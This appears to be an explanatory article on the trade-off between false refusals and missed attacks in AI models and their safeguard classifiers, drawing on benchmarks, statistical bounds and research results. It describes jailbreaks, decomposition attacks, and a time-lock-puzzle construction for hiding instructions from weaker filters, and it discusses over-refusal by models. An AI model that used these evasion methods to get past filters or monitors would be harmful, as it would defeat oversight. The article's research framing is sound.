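# Adversarial attackers and the separation between harmful and harmless requests to AI models

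## What it means to tell harmful requests from harmless ones

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to help users but to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons, breaking into computers or defrauding people. Some companies add a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The model and its safeguards have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, often with little to go on except the text. For example, most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous together probably want to avoid an accident, but a few may want to cause harm.

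Such a system can make two errors. In a *false refusal*, which researchers also call over-refusal, the system refuses a legitimate user's request, blocks it or passes it to a weaker model. In a *missed attack*, the system fulfills a harmful request.

Models sometimes refuse plainly harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, along with 200 harmful questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 model, running with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. In one case it mistook a question about where to buy a can of coke for one about drugs. Röttger and colleagues think models are reacting to single words, so that "kill" triggers a refusal even when the user wants to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

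People disagree about how much false refusals matter. Röttger and colleagues thought it reasonable to tolerate some, since refusing a harmless question does not obviously hurt anyone. In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic tells them never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, because people lose information and legitimate work goes undone. At high volume, even a low false-refusal rate can mean refusing many legitimate requests. A system that receives a million requests, a hundred of them harmful, will refuse about ten thousand legitimate ones if its false-refusal rate is 1%.

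### One threshold, two errors

Suppose a system gives every request a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and refuses those that score above a threshold. In an invented example with 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, a threshold of 8 leads the system to refuse 2 harmless requests and miss 40 harmful ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to 5 to catch more harmful requests, the system refuses 20 harmless requests and misses 10 harmful ones. The scores have not changed, so the system is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Moving the threshold can reduce either type of error but not both at once, and no threshold eliminates both as long as some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones.

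Developers sometimes make this shift on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through.

The other remedy is to improve the scores. Suppose the developer retrains the system so that the question about the Python process drops from 7 to 1, while a veiled request for help with fraud rises from 4 to 9. After enough corrections like these, the system might refuse 5 harmless requests and miss 4 harmful ones at the same threshold of 5, fewer of each than before. This is an improvement in *separation*, which is how well the information a system has about a request distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A system can gain separation by reading the same text more intelligently or by using information outside the text, such as what the user asked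 earlier or proof of where the user works.

### Moving along the frontier and moving it outward

Picture a graph. The horizontal axis shows the share of harmless requests that get help, and the vertical axis shows the share of harmful requests that get none. A system that answers everything sits at the bottom right, and a system that refuses everything sits at the top left, perfectly harmless and of no use. The ideal is the top right corner. For any given level of separation there is a curve from one extreme to the other marking the best a system can do, and this is the *trade-off frontier*: the lowest missed-attack rate attainable at each rate of false refusals. With no separation at all, the curve is a straight line, because refusing half of all requests at random stops half the attacks and turns away half the legitimate users. Better separation makes the curve bulge towards the ideal corner.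 (Its exact shape follows from how far the scores of the two kinds of request overlap.)

Changing the threshold moves a system along the frontier. Improving separation moves the frontier outward.

The *XSTest* results show both movements. Mistral's 7B model, run without any safety instructions, fully refused 0.8% of the harmless questions and fully complied with 64% of the harmful ones. With a system prompt telling it to be careful, it refused 9.6% of the harmless questions and complied with 3.5% of the harmful ones. The prompt made the model much safer but less useful to ordinary users. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 6.4% of the harmless questions and complied with 0.5% of the harmful ones, so it did better than the cautious Mistral on both counts, which a difference in caution alone would not explain.

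A more recent experiment shows the same thing inside a single model. *OPIUM* (2026) starts from steering, a technique that pushes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with refusal. Plain steering cut the share of harmful prompts that the model Qwen2.5-7B complied with from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full help on harmless prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. The method that *OPIUM* proposes did better than the unsteered model on both measures, with 27.5% compliance on harmful prompts and 61.3% full help on harmless ones. But it reduced harmful compliance much less than plain steering did, so a developer who cares mainly about harmful answers might still prefer plain steering.

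Comparisons across many models are harder to interpret. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the trained parameters. Five of their results on a test set called OR-Bench show how widely models scatter:

| Model | False refusals | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
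| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen has lower rates of both errors than Llama and Airavata. No other model in the table beats DeepSeek or Falcon on both, though each does poorly on one of them. Across all 21 models the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032), but this does not show that there is no trade-off. Models differ in how well they separate harmful from harmless requests as well as in the threshold at which they refuse, so a trade-off within every model can disappear when good models are compared with bad ones. The missed-attack rates are also the less reliable of the two, because the two AI judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed closely about refusals and much less about which answers were harmful.

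### Three ways to lose separation

Someone who wants harmful help has a reason to make the request look harmless. For example, an assistant for readers of detective novels might be instructed never to reveal who the murderer is.

A reader could ask it for a letter in which the detective, long retired, reminisces about the case and names the culprit in passing. This is a toy example of a *jailbreak*, a prompt worded so that a model or its safeguards allow what they are meant to refuse. Here the wording hides the reader's purpose. Small changes in wording can also determine whether a model answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a material used in fireworks. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused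 the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

The reader could also ask, in separate conversations, which characters attend the wedding in the last chapter, who inherits the house and who has left the village by then. No single answer reveals the murderer, but together they may leave only one suspect. This is a *decomposition attack*, in which the attacker splits a forbidden task into requests that are each acceptable alone and combines the answers. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) stress how this differs from a jailbreak. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces an answer it should have withheld, which a filter that reads answers could catch, whereas a decomposition attack can succeed without any such answer.

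In the remaining case, the attacker does not disguise the request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, includes the question of which documents one needs to verify someone's identity. An employer checking a job candidate might ask it, and so might someone planning to impersonate another person. This is a *dual-use request*, one that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, so an attacker's request can match a legitimate one word for word.

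A developer would have to address each of these losses differently. A disguised request still has to ask for what the attacker wants, so a model that reads more carefully may see through the disguise. When the attacker spreads the purpose across several requests, no single request contains it, and the system has to connect requests that may arrive days apart or from different accounts. When a harmful request is identical to a legitimate one, reading the text more carefully does not help, so the developer needs outside information about the person asking or has to treat everyone who sends those words the same way.

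For that last case, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the answer that works best for the whole group, so the answer acts as a policy. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, but it can help with a task when most senders have bad intentions if the harm they could do is small.

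A policy can allow partial answers as well as full answers and refusals. Yuan and colleagues trained models to judge the safety of the answer they are about to give instead of the intent behind the request, so an ambiguous question may get general guidance without the dangerous detail. This makes the dilemma less severe, but a partial answer can still give a professional too little information and an attacker too much. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. An AI grader often rated general answers to the ambiguous version unsafe, even when they contained no step-by-step instructions. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task did much better.

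In any test built this way, a model can respond differently to the malicious version because that version states or implies its purpose. But an attacker who wants the underlying capability can leave the purpose out and send the harmless version.

### Requests that react to the system

Most of the figures above come from *fixed test sets*, lists of prompts that researchers wrote before the defence existed and did not change in response to it. They make comparison fair and repeatable, but they leave out the *adaptive attacker*, who studies a particular defence, changes the attack in response and tries again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers routinely test new defences on old jailbreak prompts, which worked on some earlier model when first published. A defence can block all of these prompts and still fail against a new variant. Röttger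 and colleagues similarly noted that their own test can reveal a model's weaknesses, but that passing it does not establish a general strength.

Attackers can also retry. If a system misses 1% of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The share of attempts that succeed can therefore be much lower than the share of harmful tasks that the attacker eventually completes, and "attack success rate" can mean either.

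Spam filters faced this problem before chatbots did. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) observed that nearly all methods for learning from data assume that the data do not depend on what the learner does. Spam broke this assumption. Early filters worked well until spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words, and when the filters caught up, the spammers changed tactics again. The paper modelled this as a game in which spammers alter their messages to get past the filter, while senders of honest mail write as before.

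The question of whether helpfulness and harmlessness trade off therefore has two versions. In the first, the mix of requests is fixed, as it roughly is for ordinary users and exactly is for an unchanging test set. Developers can then correct the system's mistakes and expect the corrections to last, because nobody is rewriting requests to undo them. This is a reason to expect the frontier to keep moving outward, though it may stop short of the ideal corner because even a mix that nobody manipulates contains some dual-use requests. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of the security questions that real users put to AI models, warns that working on one type of error alone makes the other worse, but it offers this as an argument for measuring both together, not as a measured result.

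A trade-off can also arise when attackers choose part of the mix of requests. They have reason to gather where the system is most permissive, which is where harmless requests are most common. In the earlier example of 1,000 people sending the same message, attackers may still be a tiny part of the crowd even if every attacker learns that the message gets through and starts to send it. But the system would then miss nearly all of them, and stopping them would mean refusing everybody else who sends the message. A low missed-attack rate on last month's attacks is weak evidence of how many attacks the system will miss after attackers change what they send.

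Attackers don't necessarily win, because disguising a request has drawbacks for them. Dalvi and colleagues include this in their model, where a spammer will not alter a message so far that it no longer sells the product. A jailbreak may likewise take rare skill or yield a worse answer, and a task may not split neatly into harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think knowledge is too interconnected for these obstacles to help much, and that any defence good enough to stop attackers from splitting up tasks will also make the model less useful to legitimate users. The disagreement is about how closely an attacker can imitate an ordinary user and still get something worth having.

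## Theory: error rates when attackers imitate ordinary users

How much attackers gain by imitating ordinary users depends on how different the two groups' requests remain. An inequality from statistics quantifies this relationship. It applies to every rule for refusing requests, including lists of banned words, safeguard classifiers and the model's own judgement.

### The basic bound

Take any rule that refuses some requests and answers the rest, and call the set of requests it refuses R. Let H(R) be the share of harmless requests that fall in R, and A(R) the share of attacks that do. The false-refusal rate is H(R) and the missed-attack rate is 1 − A(R), so

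false refusals + missed attacks = 1 − [A(R) − H(R)].

The defender wants to choose the set R that makes the difference in brackets as large as possible. The maximum is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of requests, so the two error rates always add up to at least 1 minus this distance. Deciding partly by chance does not help, because the error rates of a randomized rule are averages of those of fixed rules.

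Suppose a hardware shop runs an AI assistant. Of its honest customers, 60% ask which lock to buy, 35% ask how to open a lock after losing the key, and 5% ask how to open one without leaving marks. Of the burglars, none ask the first question, 30% ask the second and 70% ask the third. Refusing only the third question stops 70% of burglars and turns away 5% of customers, a difference of 65 percentage points. No other choice of questions to refuse gives a larger difference, so the distance is 0.65 and the two error rates must add up to at least 35%. Here, 5% of customers are refused and 30% of burglars get an answer. Refusing the second question as well would stop every burglar but turn away 40% of customers.

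The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, gives the best order in which to refuse questions. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) applies it to jailbreaks. For any given rate of false refusals, a model misses the fewest attacks if it first refuses the questions with the highest ratio of frequency among attackers to frequency among harmless users. Burglars ask about leaving no marks 14 times as often as customers do, but ask about lost keys slightly less often, so the model should refuse questions about marks first. Refusing more and more questions in this order traces out the frontier of the trade-off between missed attacks and false refusals.

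The distance falls to zero if burglars ask the three questions in the same proportions as customers. The frontier is then the straight line of a system with no separation, where the error rates always add up to 100%. Partial answers don't change this, since both groups receive the same mix of them.

However, burglars have no use for advice on which lock to buy, so they would do better to ask only about lost keys than to copy the whole mix of requests. The distance over all requests is then 0.65 again, because 100% of burglars and 35% of customers ask about lost keys, and the shop can stop every burglar by refusing that question. But among the people who ask it, the distance between burglars and customers is zero, and the whole burden of the defence falls on customers who really have lost their keys.

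A false-refusal rate averaged over all users can hide the harm to a small group. Suppose that one in a thousand legitimate requests asks for help finding flaws in software, and that every attacker sends exactly those requests. A company can stop all the attackers by refusing every such request, and its false-refusal rate will be only 0.1%, but the security researchers who sent the legitimate ones will get no help.

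### A worked example with scores

Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score on an open-ended scale. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1), and those of harmful requests follow N(5,1). If the system refuses every request that scores above 3.09, it refuses 0.1% of harmless requests and misses about 2.8% of harmful ones.

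Attackers then change their requests so that the mean score falls from 5 to 2. At the old threshold, the system now misses about 86% of attacks. To get back to 2.8%, the developer has to lower the threshold to 0.09, at which the system refuses about 46% of harmless requests. The same calculation for other degrees of imitation gives:

| Mean score of attacks | Missed attacks at a threshold of 3.09 | False refusals needed to hold missed attacks at 2.8% | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates |
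|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 18% | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 54% | 14% | 13% |
| 2 | 86% | 46% | 32% |
| 1 | 98% | 82% | 62% |
| 0 | 99.9% | 97% | 100% |

The last column is 1 minus the total variation distance. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the exact figures matter less than how unevenly refusals of harmless requests rise as attackers get closer to ordinary users. When attackers move from 5 to 4, the developer can restore the old missed-attack rate by refusing less than an additional 2% of harmless requests. When they move from 3 to 2, the developer has to refuse an additional 32%.

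Overall accuracy hardly reflects these errors. In a million requests, a hundred of them harmful, the system with the old threshold would miss 86 of the disguised attacks and refuse about a thousand harmless requests, yet still be right about 99.9% of the time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a general formula for the loss. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however small the average error on ordinary traffic.

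### Repeated attempts

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, this chance rises from about 63% for 100 attempts to about 99.3% for 500.

This means a system has to be stricter. In the example with scores, suppose the attackers don't disguise their requests, so their mean stays at 5, but each can make 500 attempts with a fresh score each time. To hold an attacker's overall chance of success at 2.8%, the system may miss only about 0.006% of individual attempts. The threshold then has to fall to about 1.14, which raises false refusals from 0.1% to about 13%. If the attackers also lower their mean score to 2, false refusals rise to about 97%.

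*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the formula works for a single harmful task, using jailbreaking data for 159 harmful prompts. The formula can mislead when p is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model complies 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the others. The average chance per attempt is again 1%, but 500 attempts at each task would complete only a tenth of the tasks, not the 99.3% that the formula predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. The chance of success on each prompt rose as the formula predicts, but the average over all prompts rose much more slowly because a few prompts very rarely worked. Llama 3 8B was an exception, since every prompt eventually worked on it.

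Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the exact curve that earlier work fitted to such averages, but agrees that the slow rise comes from differences between prompts. His model, fitted on up to 100 variations of each prompt, predicted success rates for up to 10,000 variations. Both analyses concern attackers who vary a prompt at random. Attackers who learn from each failure may succeed sooner, but Biroli's model excludes such attacks.

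Repeated requests also give the defender more evidence. In a similar debate about detecting AI-written text, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used total variation distance to show that even the best possible detector gets worse as machine text becomes more like human text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) responded that the distance between collections of samples approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the distance between single samples is exactly zero. In the example with scores, when attackers have a mean of 2, the defender's error rates add up to at least 32%. If the defender can judge four independent requests from the same sender together, this minimum falls to 4.6%. The gain disappears if the attacker sends the four requests from accounts that the defender cannot connect, or if each request exactly matches a legitimate one.

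### Overlap in the scores and overlap in the requests

Attackers' scores can drop from 5 to 2 for two reasons. The attackers may have found wording that this classifier scores incorrectly, although a better classifier would still detect their intent. Or they may now be sending requests that harmless users also send.

A better classifier can move the scores of the two groups of requests further apart, but only as far apart as the requests themselves are. The classifier computes its scores from the requests, so any set of scores corresponds to a set of requests. Any further separation has to come from information outside the text. In the test set that Uppaal and colleagues built, each ambiguous prompt comes with one note describing a plausible innocent meaning and another describing its potential for misuse, and both are correct readings of the same words.

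It is often hard to tell from an experiment which kind of overlap is present. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, tested eight jailbreak methods on 11 models, using a second copy of each model as a filter that rated incoming requests. The filters let through 0.2% to 16% of requests, on average, when the method left conspicuous traces in the text. They let through 50% to 75% with three methods that made requests look ordinary.

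For two of those three methods, much of the overlap between harmful and harmless requests seems to depend on which model is filtering them. DeepSeek-v3 let through 99% and 100% of the requests, while GPT-5 let through only 8% and 1%. But Xu and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests each filter blocked, so GPT-5 may block more requests of every kind rather than be better at telling them apart. The third method got 73% of its requests past GPT-5 too, but those requests may still have been distinguishable from harmless ones, since a better filter might have caught them. It is also unclear how useful the answers would have been, because the AI judge counted information that someone could plausibly misuse as unsafe.

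### What limits imitation

An attacker's disguised request must still get the model to give the harmful answer, just as spam must still sell something, and this limits how closely the request can resemble an ordinary one.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the lowest possible error rate when an attacker can change each example only within set limits. If the attacker can make two examples from different classes identical, no classifier can get both right. When the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the largest share of examples that the attacker can pair off in this way. With no attacker, the result reduces to the basic bound.

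In that setting the attacker can alter examples of both classes, whereas honest users of an AI model don't rewrite their requests to help attackers. In both cases, the error rate depends on how far apart the two classes remain after attackers have used the best disguise that still gets them what they want.

Suppose the threshold is again 3.09 and each point by which attackers lower their mean score reduces the chance that an answer is useful by 20 percentage points. Undisguised attacks get past the system 2.8% of the time, and the answers are always useful. Attacks with a mean of 2 get past 86% of the time, but only 40% of the answers are useful, so about 34% of attempts succeed. Attacks with a mean of 0 nearly always get past, but the answers are never useful. Attackers do best with a mean between 2 and 3, where about 36% of attempts succeed. This is a serious failure, but much smaller than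 the missed-attack rate of 86% suggests.

How much attackers lose by imitating ordinary users depends on the kind of attack. Only experiments can show how much a jailbreak degrades the answers. Attackers who split a task lose less because they can ask for less in each request, and those with a dual-use request don't need to disguise it at all.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Detecting the difference between two sets of requests can also take more computing power than some readers have. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to construct an extreme case. They assume that a company does not trust its model and puts a filter in front of it that has less computing time than the model. Limiting the filter's computing time is a natural assumption, because a filter that used as much as the model would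 be expensive to run on every request.

The construction relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which the sender can create quickly but others can solve only with a long computation. In the version Ball and colleagues use, solving the puzzle means squaring a number repeatedly. As far as anyone knows, the steps must be done in order, so extra computers don't speed it up. The sender knows a secret that provides a shortcut.

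An attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. The locked message looks like random digits until someone solves the puzzle. A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random digits to choose between equally suitable words. The attacker's program uses the digits of the locked message instead, so its output reads like any other harmless prompt. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. The filter has to accept or reject the prompt before it could have solved the puzzle, so it cannot detect the instruction.

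Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is an attacker and a model for which no filter much faster than the model can reliably distinguish the attacker's prompts from harmless ones. In terms of the basic bound, A(R) − H(R) is close to zero for every such filter, so its two error rates add up to nearly 100%. The distance between the two kinds of prompt may still be large, but only a slower filter can use it to tell them apart. Two further theorems cover filters with far more computing time, but they assume that the model cooperates with attackers, for instance by sharing a secret key with them.

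Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters that read answers is stronger in one respect, because it holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. For every model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. The standard represents real-world consequences that nobody can work out in time by reading the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem fits an untrustworthy model better than a user who wants dangerous instructions, because that user has to be able to understand the answer, and a filter can usually interpret it too, unless it is in a code that only the user can read.

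Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. The theorems show that filters fail for some possible models, but not that they fail for the models people use. The model in the proof searches every prompt for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this may be contrived, but reply that apparently artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million from smart contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case.

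Ordinary jailbreaks exploit a milder form of the same gap whenever a model understands a disguised request that a smaller classifier doesn't. A developer can close this gap with a stronger filter. Ball and colleagues doubt that this makes sense, because a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could replace the model. Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that an equally capable filter is still useful. One jailbreak drew unsafe answers from the undefended models in 61% of attempts, but copies of the same models let through 2% when their only task was to rate the requests.

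The prompt theorem also leaves out a model's own refusals. A model that can unlock a hidden instruction can also read it and could decline to follow it. The model in the proof obeys because Ball and colleagues designed it to. In real systems, refusals come from both the filter and the model, in proportions that vary widely. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, kept the defence, the target models and the test prompts the same and found that the filter accounted for none of the refusals in one setting, 41–45% in another and 99% in a third. A proof about filters alone therefore can't show how well the whole system performs.

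A *probe* falls between a filter and the model's own judgement. It is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model processes a request, so it may benefit from what the model has already computed. Ball and colleagues' theorems concern filters without access to this activity. But *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can break probes trained on about 168,000 examples to tell harmless from malicious requests.

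The basic bound has no such gaps. It covers filters, probes and the model's own judgement, because none of them can detect a difference that is absent from all the information the system receives.

Other impossibility theorems have different limits. Amer and colleagues prove that, if a model can produce every possible string of text, a perfect filter for its answers exists only if an algorithm can decide which answers break the rules. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it would do something harmful, so a perfect filter for programs is impossible. However, the theorem doesn't account for how often mistakes occur, and all of them might involve texts that nobody ever writes. Amer and colleagues stress that it sets no minimum for the average error, and that a perfect filter does exist in principle once answers have a maximum length. Their work leaves open whether such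 a filter is computationally practical, a question they see Ball and colleagues' work as addressing.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. If such a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it must leave some prompt on the exact border of safety unchanged. Clearly unsafe prompts get through only under further conditions. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that blocks requests, because such a classifier treats similar prompts very differently when they fall on opposite sides of its threshold.

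### The dispute over image classifiers

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture of a cat by changing each pixel too slightly for people to notice. Training a classifier to resist such changes usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images, and image recognition researchers have argued about whether this loss is unavoidable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can lie in the data itself. They described an artificial task with one strong clue, which points to the right answer 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak clue is almost useless alone, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak clues, each needs to lean towards the right answer by only 0.03 standard deviations to reach that accuracy. An attacker who can shift every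 clue by 0.06 standard deviations makes the weak clues look exactly as they would if the other answer were right. That shift is too small to reverse the strong clue.

The strong clue is wrong in 5% of ordinary examples, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples must follow the weak clues in at least four-fifths of those cases. In the other 95%, an attacker can change the weak clues so that they contradict a correct strong clue. These cases look the same as the ordinary contradictions, so the classifier still follows the weak clues in at least four-fifths of them, and it is right at most 19% of the time overall. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker. More training data would not help, because no classifier for this task is both highly accurate and highly robust.

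Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) concluded in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict for real images, because images from different classes are far enough apart. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest image of a different class in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, images from different classes always differed by at least 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks in the usual experiments change each pixel by at most 0.031, which is too little to make two such images identical even if both are changed. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class can therefore be both accurate and robust.

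The classifiers they trained still fell well short of this. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 94% accuracy on normal images and 0% under attack, while their most robust method gave 85% and 52%. Bhagoji and colleagues had likewise found that robustly trained classifiers made more errors than their lower bound required, and that the gap grew as attackers became stronger. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) later warned that a robust and accurate classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from data. For images, then, the trade-off persists in practice, but overlap between the classes does not explain it.

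A sufficiently good reader may recognize a jailbreak as a harmful request, much as people still see a cat in Yang and colleagues' altered photograph. But their experiments limit how much the pixels can change, and nothing similarly limits how an attacker can reword a request. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that small pixel changes cover only a fraction of possible attacks, and named identifying criminal activity as a task that requires a much broader kind of robustness.

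Dual-use requests are closer to the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented. Tone, vocabulary and stated purpose are useful clues about ordinary users, but an attacker can easily copy all of them. The information that the answer must contain is harder to fake. A system that relies only on that information is difficult to fool, but it has to treat a professional who needs the information the same way as an attacker who wants it.

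The comparison with images fails because a photograph's correct label can be determined from the photograph itself, whereas the harm in a request can depend on who sent it. Yang and colleagues found an image in one of their datasets that appeared more than once with different labels, and they set it aside as a flaw in the data. With dual-use requests, it is normal for the same text to have different labels.

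## Fixed test sets: fewer false refusals and fewer harmful answers at once

Anyone who tests how a model handles requests has to decide in advance which ones it should refuse. This is easy for some requests and nearly impossible for others, and most test sets consist of the easier ones. Newer models often refuse fewer harmless requests and answer fewer harmful ones than older models do on these test sets.

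### How paired tests work

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful prompts. Researchers therefore add harmless prompts and report a second score for them. The harmless prompts have to resemble the harmful ones, since even a crude filter can distinguish a request for a cake recipe from a request for bomb-making instructions.

*XSTest* includes harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives each of its 500 harmful prompts its own harmless counterpart. One harmful prompt asks for a retelling of a 1950 Boston robbery, set in the present day, with details of how the thieves disable modern security systems. Its counterpart asks only for an account of the robbery. The test covers three areas: explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; political violence and terrorism;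 and crime and fraud.

The harmless half is simple to score. An AI judge classifies each response as a refusal or not, and the one Knight and colleagues chose was right about 95% of the time.

Responses to the harmful prompts are harder to score. Some early tests searched responses for words such as "sorry", which fails when a model apologizes and then helps anyway. For each harmful prompt in *FORTRESS*, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous response would contain, such as instructions for a particular kind of attack. Three AI models answer each question, and the majority decides. If two questions out of five get a yes, the response scores 40 out of 100. The tested model's risk score is the average over all 500 prompts. These automatic judgements agreed with human ones about 89% of the time.

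A risk score differs from a missed-attack rate because a score of 20 could mean either that one response in five contains everything the experts were worried about or that every response contains a fifth of it. The first case would probably be more useful to an attacker.

### Training methods that improved both scores

Developers used to train models mainly on examples of requests to answer and requests to refuse. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, a method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI first gives a model the relevant safety rules and has it reason about sample requests. It then trains the model on good examples of this reasoning but leaves out the rules, so the model has to learn to recall them and work out how they apply. OpenAI reported that this made its models both harder to jailbreak and less likely to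 refuse harmless requests. Both gains are plausible, because a model that reasons about a request before answering is more likely to recognize a disguised harmful request and to notice that a question about killing a Python process is harmless.

The model still had to decide whether to answer or refuse. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced this choice with *safe completions*, Yuan and colleagues' term for their method of judging the answer instead of the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues point out that a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display might be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives. A model that judges the request has to guess which, and a wrong guess means either a false refusal or a complete answer for a bomb maker. A model that judges the answer might explain the general principles of ignition and leave out the figures, whoever is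 asking. The developer still has to set a threshold, but it now applies to the amount of detail in an answer.

OpenAI used safe completions in its GPT-5 models and compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3, which it had trained to refuse. The GPT-5 model was safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and much more helpful overall. Its remaining failures were also less severe. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, but OpenAI saw the same gains in controlled experiments.

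Safe completions also complicate the scoring. A vague answer to a legitimate question is not a refusal, and a vague answer to a harmful one may not count as harmful. If a test counts only refusals and harmful answers, a model could therefore improve on both by becoming vaguer. OpenAI's comparison is more informative than such a test because OpenAI also measured how helpful the answers were.

Other training methods have reduced harmful answers only by causing many more false refusals. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, compared several methods of protecting small open-weight models against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Some of their results for Llama-3-8B, with the attack success rate given as a share of attempts by one jailbreak method, were:

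| Extra training | Attack success rate | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OR-Bench | False refusals, PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| Examples of refusals | 19.5% | 27.2% | 22.0% | 57.3% |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5% | 23.6% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

*Circuit breaking* changes the model's internal activity on harmful material so that it no longer leads to a harmful answer. Lu and colleagues found that this also disrupts activity on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as what methamphetamine does to the body. Their method, X-Boundary, pushes harmful and harmless activity apart while it erases the harmful activity.

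X-Boundary stopped as many attacks as circuit breaking and caused far fewer false refusals, so it improved the trade-off between safety and false refusals. Compared with the original model, false refusals did not change on OR-Bench but doubled on PHTest, so testing on OR-Bench alone would have missed the increase.

### The spread across models in 2025

Knight and colleagues ran *FORTRESS* on 26 models from several developers. Those that refused more harmless prompts usually gave less harmful help. Seven of the results were:

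| Model | Risk score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6% |

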